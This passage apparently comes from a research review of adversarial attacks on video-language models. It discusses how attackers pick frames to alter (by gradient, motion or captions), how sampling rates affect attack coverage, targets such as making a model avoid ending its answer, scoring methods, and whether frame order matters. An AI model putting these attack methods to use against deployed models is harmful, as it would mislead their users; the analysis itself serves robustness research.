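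Gradient-based selection should also work in principle. Binchi Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the model's input preparation as a differentiable function, so that gradients reach the original pixels. A frame that the sampler skips has a gradient of exactly zero, so ranking frames by gradient would put it last. If the sampler chooses frames by their content, altering a frame might also change which frames are selected, but an ordinary gradient does not capture this effect because the selection changes abruptly.

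None of the six attacks ranks the frames of a video-language model by gradient. FMM-Attack and FeatureFool use movement instead, and the driving study uses captions. FeatureFool's results give some support for using movement, but only on classifiers. Its pattern fooled C3D on 70% of UCF101 clips when taken from the frame with the most movement and on 53% when taken from a random frame. This comparison tested where to take the pattern from, not which frames to alter. When Xu and colleagues chose which frames to alter in attacks on classifiers, strong movement was a poor guide compared with gradients.

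The argument for changing the first frames relied on a recurrent network that retains most of its state at every step, so it does not carry over in its original form. In a causal language model, early frames can also affect more tokens than late frames can, but how much of that effect remains depends on attention, and the answer can draw directly on any frame. A late frame that closely matches the question could therefore matter more than the first one.

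Attacks on action recognition models could also rely on a fixed clip. Hwang and colleagues could cover every possible starting point in I3D by changing four frames in every 32, because the vulnerable positions recurred every 4 frames. In a video-language model, the distance between sampled frames instead depends on the length of the video and the sampling rate. In the 150-frame example, this distance is about 50, 17 or 8 frames. An attacker who does not know these settings would have to alter more frames or accept that the model will sometimes sample none of the altered ones.

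Video-language models answer in text instead of choosing from a fixed set of labels, so an attacker has no single rival label to push ahead of the correct one. The newer attacks instead change the visual features, raise the probability of particular words or make the model less likely to end its answer. Researchers can't measure success just by comparing two labels, so they need a question, a reference answer and a way to judge the text. FMM-Attack's results show that the same attack can look more or less effective depending on whether GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or a word-based measure is used to score it.

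### How much does temporal order matter?

A change in one frame could alter how a model interprets the clean frames around it, but this depends partly on how much the model uses frame order. Bin Jahlan and colleagues write that these models get the meaning of a video from motion and the sequence of events, and that their second stage disrupts this. Their results do not isolate that effect, because the second stage also adds more noise and computes it with a different model. On BDD100K, the structural similarity between original and altered frames fell from 0.93 to 0.82, so the stronger changes alone might explain much of the higher success rate.

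Several successful attacks hardly use temporal order. CAVALRY-V's generator processes every frame as a separate image, although its training included frames from the same video. TokRA computes the changes for each pair of frames separately, and FeatureFool puts the same pattern everywhere. An attacker who can alter every frame evidently does not need to exploit the order of events. The models may still use that order, since an attack that corrupts every frame can succeed whether or not they do.

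Researchers could directly measure how much a video-language model relies on frame order by asking it the same questions about clean videos with the frames in order, with the frames shuffled and with one frame repeated, much as Hwang and colleagues did for classifiers. The main experiments in the six attack studies do not include this comparison. Some of the questions would have to depend on order, such as whether a person opened or closed a door. If shuffling barely lowered the model's accuracy even on those questions, an altered frame would act mostly as one misleading picture among several. If accuracy fell sharply, changing a frame at the right moment might also mislead the model about what happened before and after it.
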